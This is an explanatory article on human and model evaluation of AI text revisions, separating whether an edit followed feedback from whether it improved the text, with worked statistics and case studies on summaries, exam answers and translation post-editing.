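# Human evaluation of AI revisions: did the edit follow the feedback, and is the text better?

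## Two separate questions about a revised text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce a text in more than one pass. A model writes a draft, and a critic, either a person or a model, writes feedback on the draft's faults. A reviser, usually a language model, then reads the feedback and rewrites the draft to produce a revision. The critic can give feedback on the revision too, and the process can repeat.

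The same model can write a text, give feedback on it and revise it. In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran such a loop for up to four rounds with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time. In one example, a model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model then criticised the program as slow, named the formula that gives the sum directly, and used it in the rewritten program. Such loops are now common. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists several AI systems for mathematics that write a proof, then repeatedly criticise and revise it. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), human specialists write the criticism, and a model uses it to improve sample answers for tests of other models.

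### Followed, better, both or neither

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council will close the Mill Street bridge to cars from 3 March in order to replace its bearings. People on foot can still cross, and the number 12 bus will run along Station Road. A model drafts this summary:

> The council will replace the bearings of the Mill Street bridge. People can still cross on foot, and the number 21 bus will run along Station Road.

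The draft leaves out the bridge closure, which is the news, and gives the wrong bus number. The critic notices only the omission and writes: "Add that the council will close the bridge to cars from 3 March." This feedback contains one request, meaning one change the critic asks for.

Researchers can ask an annotator, a person who judges texts according to written instructions, whether the reviser followed the feedback and whether the revision is better than the draft. To answer the first question, the annotator needs the feedback and can ignore most of the other material. Judging whether the summary is better requires the newspaper report but not the feedback. Either answer can be yes or no regardless of the other.

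| Revision | Followed? | Better? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council will close the Mill Street bridge to cars from 3 March to replace its bearings. People can still cross on foot, and the number 21 bus will run along Station Road. | Yes | Yes | The main fact is there. The wrong bus number remains. |
| The council will close the Mill Street bridge to cars and to people on foot from 3 March. | Yes | No | The closure is there, but the text is now wrong about people on foot and has lost the bus route. |
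| The council will replace the bearings of the Mill Street bridge. People can still cross on foot, and the number 12 bus will run along Station Road. | No | Yes | The closure is still missing, but the bus number is right. |
| The council is going to replace the Mill Street bridge's bearings. People can still cross on foot, and the number 21 bus will run along Station Road. | No | No | Only the wording has changed. |

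The new mistake about people on foot is a regression: something right in the draft that is wrong or missing after the revision.

Both mixed cases occur in practice. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved accuracy less, and less consistently. The texts got better, but mostly not because revision corrected errors in the drafts.

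*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) gives figures on how often models act on feedback without improving their work. Seven current models wrote data science projects, graded them against a rubric of 26 items, and revised them after reading the grades and comments. When a project had lost marks on an item, the model that wrote it changed a file related to that item in 76% of cases. After such a change, the mark rose in 47% of cases, fell in 6%, and stayed the same in the rest. A changed file is only a rough sign that the model acted on the comment, and a stricter test of whether it followed the feedback might give a different share.

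Most real feedback makes several requests, so the follow rate, or how often the reviser carried out the feedback, depends on whether it is measured per request or per revision. If a reviser makes three of four requested changes in every text, its follow rate is 75% per request but 0% per revision when the annotator requires all four.

### Why two percentages are not enough

Suppose annotators judge 200 edits, and the researchers report that 70% followed the feedback and 63% are better than the draft. These totals don't show whether following the feedback improved the texts, though a reader will probably assume that it did. Both of the following tables produce these totals.

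Table A

| | Better | Not better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 92 | 48 | 140 |
| Not followed | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

Table B

| | Better | Not better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Not followed | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

In table A, 66% of the edits that followed the feedback improved the draft (92 of 140), as did 57% of the edits that didn't (34 of 60). Overall, 63% of the edits improved the draft, so if following the feedback had nothing to do with improvement, we would expect about 88 of the 140 to be better, compared with the actual 92. In table B, the shares are 86% and 10%, so a reviser that ignores the feedback rarely improves the text.

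A developer would respond differently to each table. In table A, making the reviser follow feedback more often would gain little, and the developer should check whether the requested changes are worth making. In table B, the feedback is good, and the problem is the 60 edits that did not follow it. With these totals, the number of edits that both followed the feedback and improved the text could be anywhere from 66 to 126, a wider range than the two tables show. At 66, every edit that did not follow the feedback would improve the text, but fewer than half of those that followed it would.

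Annotators therefore have to answer both questions about the same edits, and researchers have to publish all four counts. Even then, the counts show only a correlation between following the feedback and improving the text. A draft with one obvious fault may be easy to correct as asked and also easy to improve without feedback. To account for this, some studies add a no-feedback control, in which the same model is told only to improve the draft. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) isolates the reviser's effect by comparing models given the same draft and the same complete, exact feedback.

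### Win rate and standard error

The column "not better" mixes revisions that are worse than the draft with revisions that are about as good. Many studies instead report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one text to another, usually with each tie counted as half a win. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) count ties this way in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, where people answered both questions about revised summaries. If 40 of the 74 edits that are not better were ties and 34 were worse, the win rate of the revisions over the drafts would be (126 + 20) / 200, or 73%. The same judgements can be reported as "63% better" or as "a win rate of 73%". A win rate of 50% means the judges found no overall difference.

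Any such percentage comes from a sample, and another 200 edits would have given a somewhat different one. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For yes-or-no answers Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of yes answers and n the number of cases. For 63% of 200 edits it is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 56% to 70%.

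The standard error of the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In table A, the share of better edits has a standard error of 4.0 points among edits that followed the feedback and 6.4 among the others. The 9-point gap therefore has a standard error of 7.6 and an interval from about −6 to +24, so two hundred edits are too few to tell whether following the feedback helped. In table B, the gap is 76 points with a standard error of 4.9, so there is no such doubt.

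The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten requests about one draft are not independent, because a reviser that misreads the draft may fail on all ten. Miller shows how to correct for this by treating related cases as a cluster. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

### Kappa

Two annotators who look at the same edit may give different answers, and the raw percentage of agreement makes them look more consistent than they are, because some agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

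κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases in which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each had given as many yes and no answers as they did, but at random. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two annotators judge whether the reviser followed the feedback in 100 edits. Both answer yes for 60 and no for 20, and they disagree on the other 20, with each annotator answering yes for ten. They agree on 80% of the edits. Each has answered yes 70 times, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. If both instead answer yes for 80 edits, never agree on a no, and split the remaining 20 evenly as before, they still agree on 80%, but chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. A good reviser follows most feedback, so nearly every answer is yes,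 and annotators who agree on 80% of edits may still be unable to identify the failures reliably.

Judging which of two texts is better tends to involve taste as well as fact. When Scheurer and colleagues had 17 annotators choose between summaries of ten Reddit posts, pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, this gives a kappa of 0.4.

### Model judges

Human judgement is slow and expensive. Scheurer and colleagues spent about $40,000 on data collection and human evaluation. Many recent studies instead use a model judge, which is a language model that answers the question an annotator would be asked. Researchers usually check its answers against people's answers on a small sample.

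In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge deciding whether a model's response broke a given rule agreed with human annotators in 86.7% of cases (kappa 0.71), while the humans agreed with one another in 88.9% (kappa 0.76). But good agreement on one kind of material does not guarantee good agreement on another. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model judge to decide whether revisions had dealt with the feedback. The judge's agreement with human annotation reached a kappa of 0.81 when the researchers had planted an error in the draft, but 0.24 when the feedback came from real conversations.

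Their study also contains a clear case where the two questions have opposite answers. The stronger of their two revisers fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. When the model judge compared the two versions directly, it chose the one written with feedback in 27.2% of pairs, chose the other in 37.8%, and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the version more likely to be correct had a win rate of 44.7%. Some of the choices against it may be fair, since the reviser often fixed the error without feedback and may have improved other things too. But others were not, because in the 205 pairs where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked it just 54.6% of the time.

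Formatting can influence model judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges chose texts with headings and bullet points more often than human readers did, although the human comparison used only two people and 30 pairs. Model judges are also inconsistent. Alexander had each grader mark the same final project three times, and the marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than the grader's own variation. Models also scored their own final projects about 9 points above the other graders' average, partly because some models give everyone high scores.

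### What depends on the answers

Revisions also serve as training data, so confusing the two questions can affect the next model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, then criticise and revise each answer four times. They trained a new model on the revisions. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic, the company behind that work, still has its Claude models critique and revise their own responses during training. Nobody can read that many revisions, so developers rely on summary figures. When Bai and colleagues inspected samples, they found that the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, so a better text doesn't prove that the feedback was right.

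An annotator can quickly check whether an edit followed a request, but a high follow rate does not show that the text improved. Suppose a developer keeps only the followed edits as training examples. Under table B, 14% of those examples would be no better than their drafts, compared with 37% of all 200 edits. Under table A, the figure would be 34%, so the filter would barely help. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that weak critiques or revisions may reinforce superficial patterns in the model being trained without improving its behaviour. Some recent work scores critics on both questions. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) judges a critique by whether the reviser takes it up and whether the aspect it targets improves.

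## Summaries revised from written feedback, with and without the feedback

In two studies of summaries, people judged both whether the revisions followed the feedback and whether the text was better. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a model summarise Reddit posts and then revise the summaries according to written feedback. Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with more posts and independent annotators. The researchers wanted good revisions as training examples for another model, so they needed to know whether the revisions were good because of the feedback.

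Both studies used GPT-3-generation models, which predate ChatGPT and often failed to follow precise requests. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues gave models sentences containing up to ten insults and asked them to remove up to three named ones, leaving everything else unchanged. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. They therefore used only the largest size for the summaries, in a version trained to follow instructions.

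### Three ways to revise a summary

In the 2023 study, annotators hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI read each post and the model's draft summary, then wrote feedback on the draft's most important fault. The feedback usually made only one request per draft, so the follow rate is easy to interpret. In the training data, 77% of the feedback concerned missing information and 16% concerned factual errors. The annotators reported that their feedback covered every important fault in 92% of cases.

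The model then revised the drafts under three conditions:

- **Without feedback.** The model saw the post and the draft, and the prompt asked for an excellent summary that was better than the draft. This is the no-feedback control.
- **With feedback.** The model also saw the feedback, and the prompt asked for a summary that incorporated it and was better than the draft. The researchers generated five revisions and picked one at random.
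- **With feedback, best of five.** The same model judged whether each of the five revisions incorporated the feedback. The researchers asked it in five different wordings and kept the revision with the highest average probability of a yes.

Annotators evaluated summaries of 500 posts. To measure quality, they ranked the summaries of each post from best to worst. They were given the post and the summaries but not the feedback, and were told to give most weight to how well a summary covered the important information. To measure whether the model had followed the feedback, annotators judged whether each revision addressed the feedback's most important point.

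The researchers also put summaries written by people through both evaluations. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| | Win rate over the draft | Most important point addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without feedback | 59.4% ± 2.1 | 30.8% ± 2.1 |
| Revised with feedback | 63.9% ± 2.0 | 49.6% ± 2.2 |
| Revised with feedback, best of five | 69.1% ± 1.9 | 57.4% ± 2.2 |
| Written by a person | 83.2% ± 1.7 | 74.0% ± 1.9 |

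Without a control, readers would give the feedback far too much credit. The model dealt with the critic's main point in about half of its revisions when it saw the feedback and in 30.8% when it did not, so the feedback accounts for 18.8 percentage points. Revisions made with the feedback beat the drafts 63.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the model was only asked for a better summary, a difference of 4.5 points.

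The people who wrote summaries from scratch did not receive the feedback as part of their task, yet 74.0% of their summaries addressed its main point. This percentage is probably higher than it would be for writers who had never seen the feedback, because the same annotator wrote both the feedback and the human summary for each post in the dataset.

### How sure is the gain of 4.5 points?

If the two groups of revisions were independent samples, the standard error of the difference in win rate would be √(2.1² + 2.0²), or 2.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to +10 points. The feedback may therefore not have improved the summaries at all. For the difference in follow rate, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the interval would run from 13 to 25 points, so the feedback clearly changed what the model wrote.

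The samples are not really independent, because both revisions start from the same draft, and a poor draft is easy to beat with or without feedback. The resulting correlation would make the standard error smaller. A correlation of 0.4 would be just enough to put the whole interval above zero, but calculating the actual correlation requires the results for each post. Annotators ranked the summaries of each post together, so the researchers could have answered the question more directly by counting how often the revision with feedback beat the one without it. Instead, they compared each revision with the draft.

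The 4.5-point gain in win rate also looks misleadingly small next to the 18.8-point rise in revisions that dealt with the main point. Even if every additional revision that dealt with the main point beat its draft, many would have done so without the feedback, since the control already had a win rate of 59.4%. If the posts concerned were typical, the win rate could rise by only 18.8 × (1 − 0.594), or 7.6 points. That is well inside the interval, so the figures are compatible with feedback that nearly always helped when the model followed it, but also with feedback that made no difference to quality.

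A cross-table of the two judgements would help distinguish these cases. Scheurer and colleagues concluded that the revisions were good partly because they incorporated the feedback, and the three conditions rank in the same order on both measures. But they did not report how often revisions that addressed the main point beat their drafts, compared with revisions that missed it. Even assuming no ties, between 13.5% and 49.6% of the revisions made with feedback could have both addressed the point and beaten the draft. At the lower figure, only about a quarter of the revisions that addressed the point would be improvements.

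The best-of-five condition has no matching control either. Its win rate is 9.7 points higher than that of the revisions without feedback, but part of this gap may come from choosing among five attempts. To separate the effect of feedback from that of selection, the researchers would have needed to also select the best of five revisions written without feedback.

### Choosing the longest revision

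The researchers tried several methods of choosing among the five revisions before settling on one. On 200 other posts, annotators ranked the revisions, and the researchers calculated how often each method's choice beat a randomly chosen revision. Choosing by the model's judgement of whether a revision incorporated the feedback had a win rate of 56.0% (± 3.0), while choosing the longest revision had a win rate of 65.0% (± 2.7).

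Length also did at least as well as two models the researchers had trained on 5,000 human comparisons of summaries, which scored 63.3% and 61.8%. Scheurer and colleagues treated length as a rule of thumb for this task and used the model's judgement in their main experiments.

Choosing the longest revision makes sense here because most of the feedback asked for missing information, and a longer revision had more room for it. The drafts averaged 29 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the limit was 48, and the human summaries averaged 41. Readers may also favour longer texts for their own sake, as a later section discusses. The researchers did not report how often the longest revision addressed the feedback, so the method that best predicted quality may have picked summaries that followed the feedback no more often than the others.

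### Why the 2022 results looked stronger

The 2022 study found a much larger effect. Revisions made with feedback incorporated at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for the control. Selection accounts for part of this gap, because the 72% is for the best of 20 revisions, which the researchers chose by how similar each was in meaning to the feedback. For a single revision chosen at random, the win rate over the draft was 60.5% with feedback and 50.3% without it, a gain of 10.2 points, with an interval from about 2 to 18 if the samples are treated as independent.

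One of the published examples concerns a woman whose boyfriend has invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. In the draft, she felt weird about accepting because she didn't want to imply that she would become their daughter one day, and she asked at the end whether this was too soon. According to the feedback, the summary should also mention that the relationship was just starting and the couple had not discussed a future together, and that she couldn't spend the day with her own mother, which was one reason for the invitation. The selected revision mentioned that the couple had not discussed a future and that she couldn't be with her mother. But it dropped her worry about becoming a daughter and her question at the end, so an annotator could reasonably say that the model had largely followed the feedback and still prefer the draft. The control changed only one capital letter and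 one comma in the draft.

The control revisions were often copies of the draft, and a copy can only tie with its draft. This helps explain why the control's win rate was almost exactly 50%. In 2023, with a different prompt and settings, the control reached 59.4%, while the revisions with feedback rose only from 60.5% to 63.9%. The measured benefit of feedback fell by more than half, mainly because the control improved.

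Scheurer and colleagues also point to the feedback itself as an explanation. In 2022, two of the researchers wrote it, under instructions to say how the summary should improve, and they often spelled out what the new version should contain. In 2023, annotators could write whatever they liked about the summary's main fault, and their comments varied much more. Another result supports this explanation. Choosing the revision most similar to the feedback, which helps only if the feedback resembles the text it asks for, worked well in 2022, but in 2023 it did no better than a random choice (48.3%).

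The evaluations also set different standards, since addressing at least one of several points is easier than addressing the most important one. In 2022 the researchers also judged the results themselves, although the two who ranked the summaries had not written the feedback. The later figures come from independent annotators and five times as many posts, so they are the better guide to what feedback from ordinary annotators achieved with these models.

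Unlike its successor, the 2022 study breaks down its results by the quality of the draft. When the draft ranked fourth out of five summaries, the revision with feedback beat it 83% of the time and the control beat it 49% of the time. When the draft ranked second, the figures were 8% and 31%. Scheurer and colleagues took this to mean that feedback helps more when there is more to fix. That is plausible, but the ranking included the revisions, so a draft can come second because its revisions turned out badly. Rating the drafts separately, before revision, would be a fairer test.

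### Critiques and model size in Constitutional AI

Feedback should add less if a model can find the faults in a draft by itself. An early sign of this came from the 2022 Constitutional AI experiments, in which a model criticised and revised its own responses to make them less harmful. Bai and colleagues compared the model's revisions after a critique with its revisions without one. They scored both with a preference model, which is trained on people's comparisons to predict which response people would choose.

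For smaller models, revisions made after a critique scored as less harmful than revisions made without one. For larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, the two scored about the same. Bai and colleagues still kept the critiques in their method because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In this comparison, unlike in the summary studies, the critique came from the model that did the revising, so it brought in no outside information, and nobody measured whether the revision followed it. The scores depended on what the preference model had learned to value. Over successive rounds, the revisions scored better on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness, so whether a revision was better depended on which quality the researchers asked about.

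### RefineBench: feedback from the marking scheme

Recent models follow written instructions far more reliably than GPT-3 did, and their first drafts are better. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including university essay questions, law exams and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. GPT-4.1 judged every version against the checklist.

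In one condition, the researchers told the model which criteria its last answer had failed. In the control, they asked it to improve the answer without saying what was wrong, and let it stop when it judged the answer finished. The table gives the percentage of answers from five of the models that met every criterion.

| Model | First answer | After four rounds without feedback | After one round with feedback | After four rounds with feedback |
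|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but they were far stronger than GPT-3, and the feedback still made a very large difference to them. The contrast with Constitutional AI makes sense if feedback matters most when the reviser can't find the fault unaided. A large model can usually recognise that its advice on hacking a neighbour's wifi is harmful, but it is much worse at identifying which point a law examiner was looking for. Gemini 2.5 Pro could produce most of what the examiners wanted once it had their criteria. In a further test, the researchers gave it the complete checklist instead of the list of failed criteria, and the share of answers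 meeting every criterion rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision.

These figures measure how well the models followed the feedback much more directly than they measure the quality of the answers. The feedback consists of the same criteria the judge applies to the next version, so a model that follows it almost has to score well. Nobody compared the final answers with the first ones as whole texts. Lee and colleagues partly addressed the overlap between feedback and scoring by giving the models only half of the criteria. The models dealt accurately with that half but struggled with the rest, which suggests that specific feedback did not lead them to improve the answer more generally.

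Specialists with doctorates judged 96.1% of 854 sampled criteria appropriate, and GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion matched human verdicts 90% of the time. That is good agreement for a single criterion, but an answer must satisfy about ten. If GPT-4.1's errors were independent, all ten verdicts would be right for only about a third of the answers. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the gap between the two conditions is much too large to come from such errors.

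### Feedback from real conversations

The 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two parts. In the first, which produced the planted errors mentioned earlier, a model took good answers to 500 difficult questions and inserted one of four types of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. It also wrote a short, casual complaint, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the error. In the second, the researchers searched collections of real conversations for messages in which users criticised an answer. They kept only criticism that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they would exclude a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

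Two models, Gemini 3 Flash (the stronger one) and Qwen3-8B (a small one), revised the answers with and without the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had resolved the issue, then compared the two versions directly. The win rate in the table is for the version written with feedback against the version written without it.

| | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Win rate of the version with feedback |
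|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 44.7% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 58.5% |
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 38.6% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 41.6% |

As with the summaries in 2023, comparison with the control shows that feedback makes the reviser more likely to address a fault, but that the reviser addresses many faults without it. The stronger model found most of the planted errors without feedback, so feedback added 9 points for it, compared with 32 for the small model.

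Some of this gain comes from learning that there is a fault. When the researchers replaced the full feedback with a blunt remark that the answer was wrong, the resolution rate rose by about 3 points for the stronger model and 10 for the small one, roughly a third of the gain from full feedback in each case. A control that is only asked to improve a text lacks both this information and the advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the advice.

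On the second question, the result is less favourable than in the summary studies, where feedback seemed to help a little. The judge preferred the version written without feedback in three of the four comparisons, including both with real feedback. But the summary studies relied on human judgement, and this judge made demonstrable mistakes with planted errors, as the previous section described. The researchers also looked at 215 cases from the real conversations in which only Gemini 3 Flash's version with feedback had resolved the issue. The judge chose that version in 34% of them. This figure is harder to interpret than the one for planted errors, because people often disagreed with the model's verdicts on whether a revision had resolved a real user's complaint.

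The researchers also tested whether an extra round of revision could combine the advantages of both versions. They took answers that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to correct without feedback and had the model revise them again with feedback. The judge preferred the new version to the old one by 51.0% to 37.6%. But when the researchers also gave the control a second round without feedback, so that both versions had been revised the same number of times, the judge preferred the control by 57.3% to 28.9%.

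No one has checked these preferences against human ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small comparison with human annotators but found the task too difficult, because the answers were long, often differed in small details, and covered topics that required many kinds of expertise. A 48-token Reddit summary is much easier to judge.

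## Translations corrected from marked errors

A translation is easier to check than a long answer to a difficult question, because the source text shows what it should contain. Translators also have an established way of recording errors, in which they mark the wrong words and note the type and severity of each error. Each mark is in effect a request for a correction, so researchers can check whether the reviser corrected the marked error and, separately, whether the whole translation improved. Correcting a machine's translation is called post-editing.

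### Marking the errors in a sentence

The usual scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came from European Union research projects. *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large 2021 study of how people evaluate translations, describes it as a standard list of error types that researchers can shorten or extend.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) use a short example. The Italian source is "Non parliamo italiano" (we don't speak Italian), and the machine translation is "I don't speak Spanish!" An annotator might mark "Spanish" as a major mistranslation, "I" as a minor one, and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error. A major error usually costs five points and a minor one costs one, so the draft has a penalty of 7. Here are three possible revisions:

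| Revision | Marked errors corrected | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| We don't speak Italian. | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| We don't understand Italian. | 3 of 3 | 5 |
| I don't speak German! | 0 of 3 | 7 |

The second revision meets every request but adds a major error, which an annotator will find only by rereading the whole sentence. The third removes the word "Spanish" but leaves the error, so a program that only checks whether the marked words have changed would count it as corrected.

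Annotators often disagree about the marks. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of professional annotators of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English. Many evaluations now use a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark the errors and their severity but not their type, then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100. This separates the two questions more than MQM does, since an MQM score is just the sum of the penalties.

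### GPT-4 lists its edits, then makes them

In *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing* (Raunak, Sharaf and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 acted as both critic and reviser. It received a source text and a draft translation from Microsoft Translator, listed the improvements it proposed, then wrote the new translation.

Native speakers of the target language checked 100 revisions in each direction between English and German, and labelled each revision by whether it included all, some or none of the model's proposed edits. GPT-4 made the edits it had proposed far more often than GPT-3.5 did.

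This label doesn't measure whether the proposals were sound. In one example, a woman finds letters "stashed in her mailbox", and the German draft says she found them "versteckt" (hidden). GPT-4 claimed that nothing in the English supported "versteckt", proposed removing it, and then did so. But "stashed" does support it, so GPT-4 followed its own proposal and lost part of the meaning. GPT-3.5 claimed that the same draft mistranslated "between", but the draft already had the correct word, "zwischen", and GPT-3.5 kept it. An annotator would have to mark that proposal as not carried out, although changing the word would have made the translation worse.

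Raunak and colleagues also published four cases in which GPT-4 made only some of the changes it had proposed. In three of them, the change it left out would have introduced a mistake, such as adding "with" after "informs" in "The dealer informs the customer". A low follow rate can therefore mean that the reviser ignored bad advice.

The researchers used COMET, a family of models trained to predict people's quality ratings, to measure whether the revisions were better. Annotators did not judge this. The version of COMET in this table compares each translation with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

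| | German–English | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 84.7 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4 revision, edits listed first | 85.3 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4 revision, no list | 85.4 | 82.8 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 translation from scratch | 85.3 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 86.5 |

Revisions scored higher than the drafts, but listing the edits first reduced the gain in all four cases. The list kept the revision closer to the draft, which limits quality when the reviser could translate better on its own. For Chinese–English, the revision scored lower than GPT-4's translation from scratch.

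In a further test, GPT-4 revised translations in which people had marked major errors, but was not shown the marks. It changed 61% of the marked passages in English–German, 71% in Chinese–English and 53% in English–Russian. A changed passage may still be wrong. On older English–German translations from five systems, GPT-3.5 changed an average of 72% of the marked passages and GPT-4 only 55%, yet GPT-4's revisions had slightly higher average quality scores (82.4 against 82.2). A model that rewrites more of the text will change more of the marked passages whether or not it recognises the errors.

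### Three levels of detail

Ki and Carpuat (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, gave the reviser marks made by someone else. They used Llama 2, a family of small open models, and 1,000 faulty translations for each of three language pairs. Each translation had one marked error. The feedback came in three levels of detail:

- **Plain request.** The prompt asked only for a better translation. This is the no-feedback control.
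- **Score.** The prompt also gave the draft's quality score out of 100.
- **Marked error.** The prompt quoted the faulty words and named the type and severity of the error.

In one example, the German translation of "The newer items are bagged only" means that new items only come with luggage. Feedback from the most detailed prompt marked "mit Gepäck versehen" (provided with luggage) as a major mistranslation.

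The table gives COMET scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for the smaller Llama model, which has 7 billion parameters. "Ten examples" means the prompt included ten sample corrections. "After training" means the researchers further trained the model on thousands of corrections before testing it.

| | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
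| Plain request | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Marked error | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Plain request, ten examples | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Marked error, ten examples | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Plain request, after training | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Marked error, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Without training, the model did no better when the error was pointed out than when given a plain request, and sometimes did worse. It seems to have made little use of the details, since it scored about as well when told only how severe the error was as when the error's location was marked too.

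Models trained with marked errors scored 4 to 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than models trained with plain requests. Ki and Carpuat conclude that training helps a model use detailed feedback. But the models trained with plain requests scored lower than the untrained model did when given a plain request and ten examples. Compared with that untrained model, the models trained with marked errors scored 3 points higher for Chinese–English, 1 point higher for English–Russian and no higher for English–German.

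Marks from xCOMET, an automatic error detector, gave better results than human marks, even though the two agreed on the faulty words in only 12% to 21% of sampled sentences. The comparison is not quite fair, because xCOMET received the same human translation that COMET later used for scoring. Its marks may have given clues about the expected wording.

For each language pair, three annotators then judged each of 50 revisions by the trained model, making 150 judgements. They rated two statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree": that the second translation was better than the first, and that it fixed errors in the first. Most responses were favourable to both statements, but for English–Russian about 40 of the 150 leaned towards disagreement. Agreement between annotators on overall quality was moderate, at 0.42 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

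One annotator commented that the revision had corrected the draft's errors but that the draft was better because it explained more. Other revisions were bad translations. In one survey item, the draft correctly translated the start of the English headline, "Organisations on high alert", but the revision began "Rüstung in Bereitschaft", which means roughly "armaments on standby".

The survey can't show whether the detailed feedback helped, because annotators saw no revisions made from a plain request. Ki and Carpuat also didn't report how often a revision that fixed the error was better overall. Annotators knew the project was about AI fixing translation errors, and the revision always came second, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

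### Does detailed feedback help newer models?

In the largest recent human evaluation, a plain request for a better translation still worked better than asking the model to list its errors first. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the literary translation study mentioned in the first section, four models translated texts and then revised their own translations. One prompt simply asked for a better version, and another had the model list the errors in MQM style before revising. Professional translators marked the errors in more than a million words of output and rated each passage from 0 to 100, without knowing which system had produced it. The table shows the change from draft to revision.

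| Model | Error score, plain request | Error score, errors listed first | Rating, plain request | Rating, errors listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +8.4 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +3.3 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +1.7 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +5.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The plain request did better on both measures for every model, though only slightly for GPT-5.2, the newest. This is evidence against using a model's own error lists as feedback, but not against detailed feedback in general. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors in drafts where a separate model judge found 643, and only 9% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 listed matched one of the judge's in type. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether the models corrected the errors they had listed.

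More specific instructions can still steer a reviser, but the text may improve less overall. When DeepSeek-V3 was prompted to concentrate on accuracy, a model judge's accuracy scores rose by 1.0 point, whereas they fell by 0.2 with the plain request. Overall quality rose by 2.3 points with the accuracy prompt and by 3.6 with the plain request.

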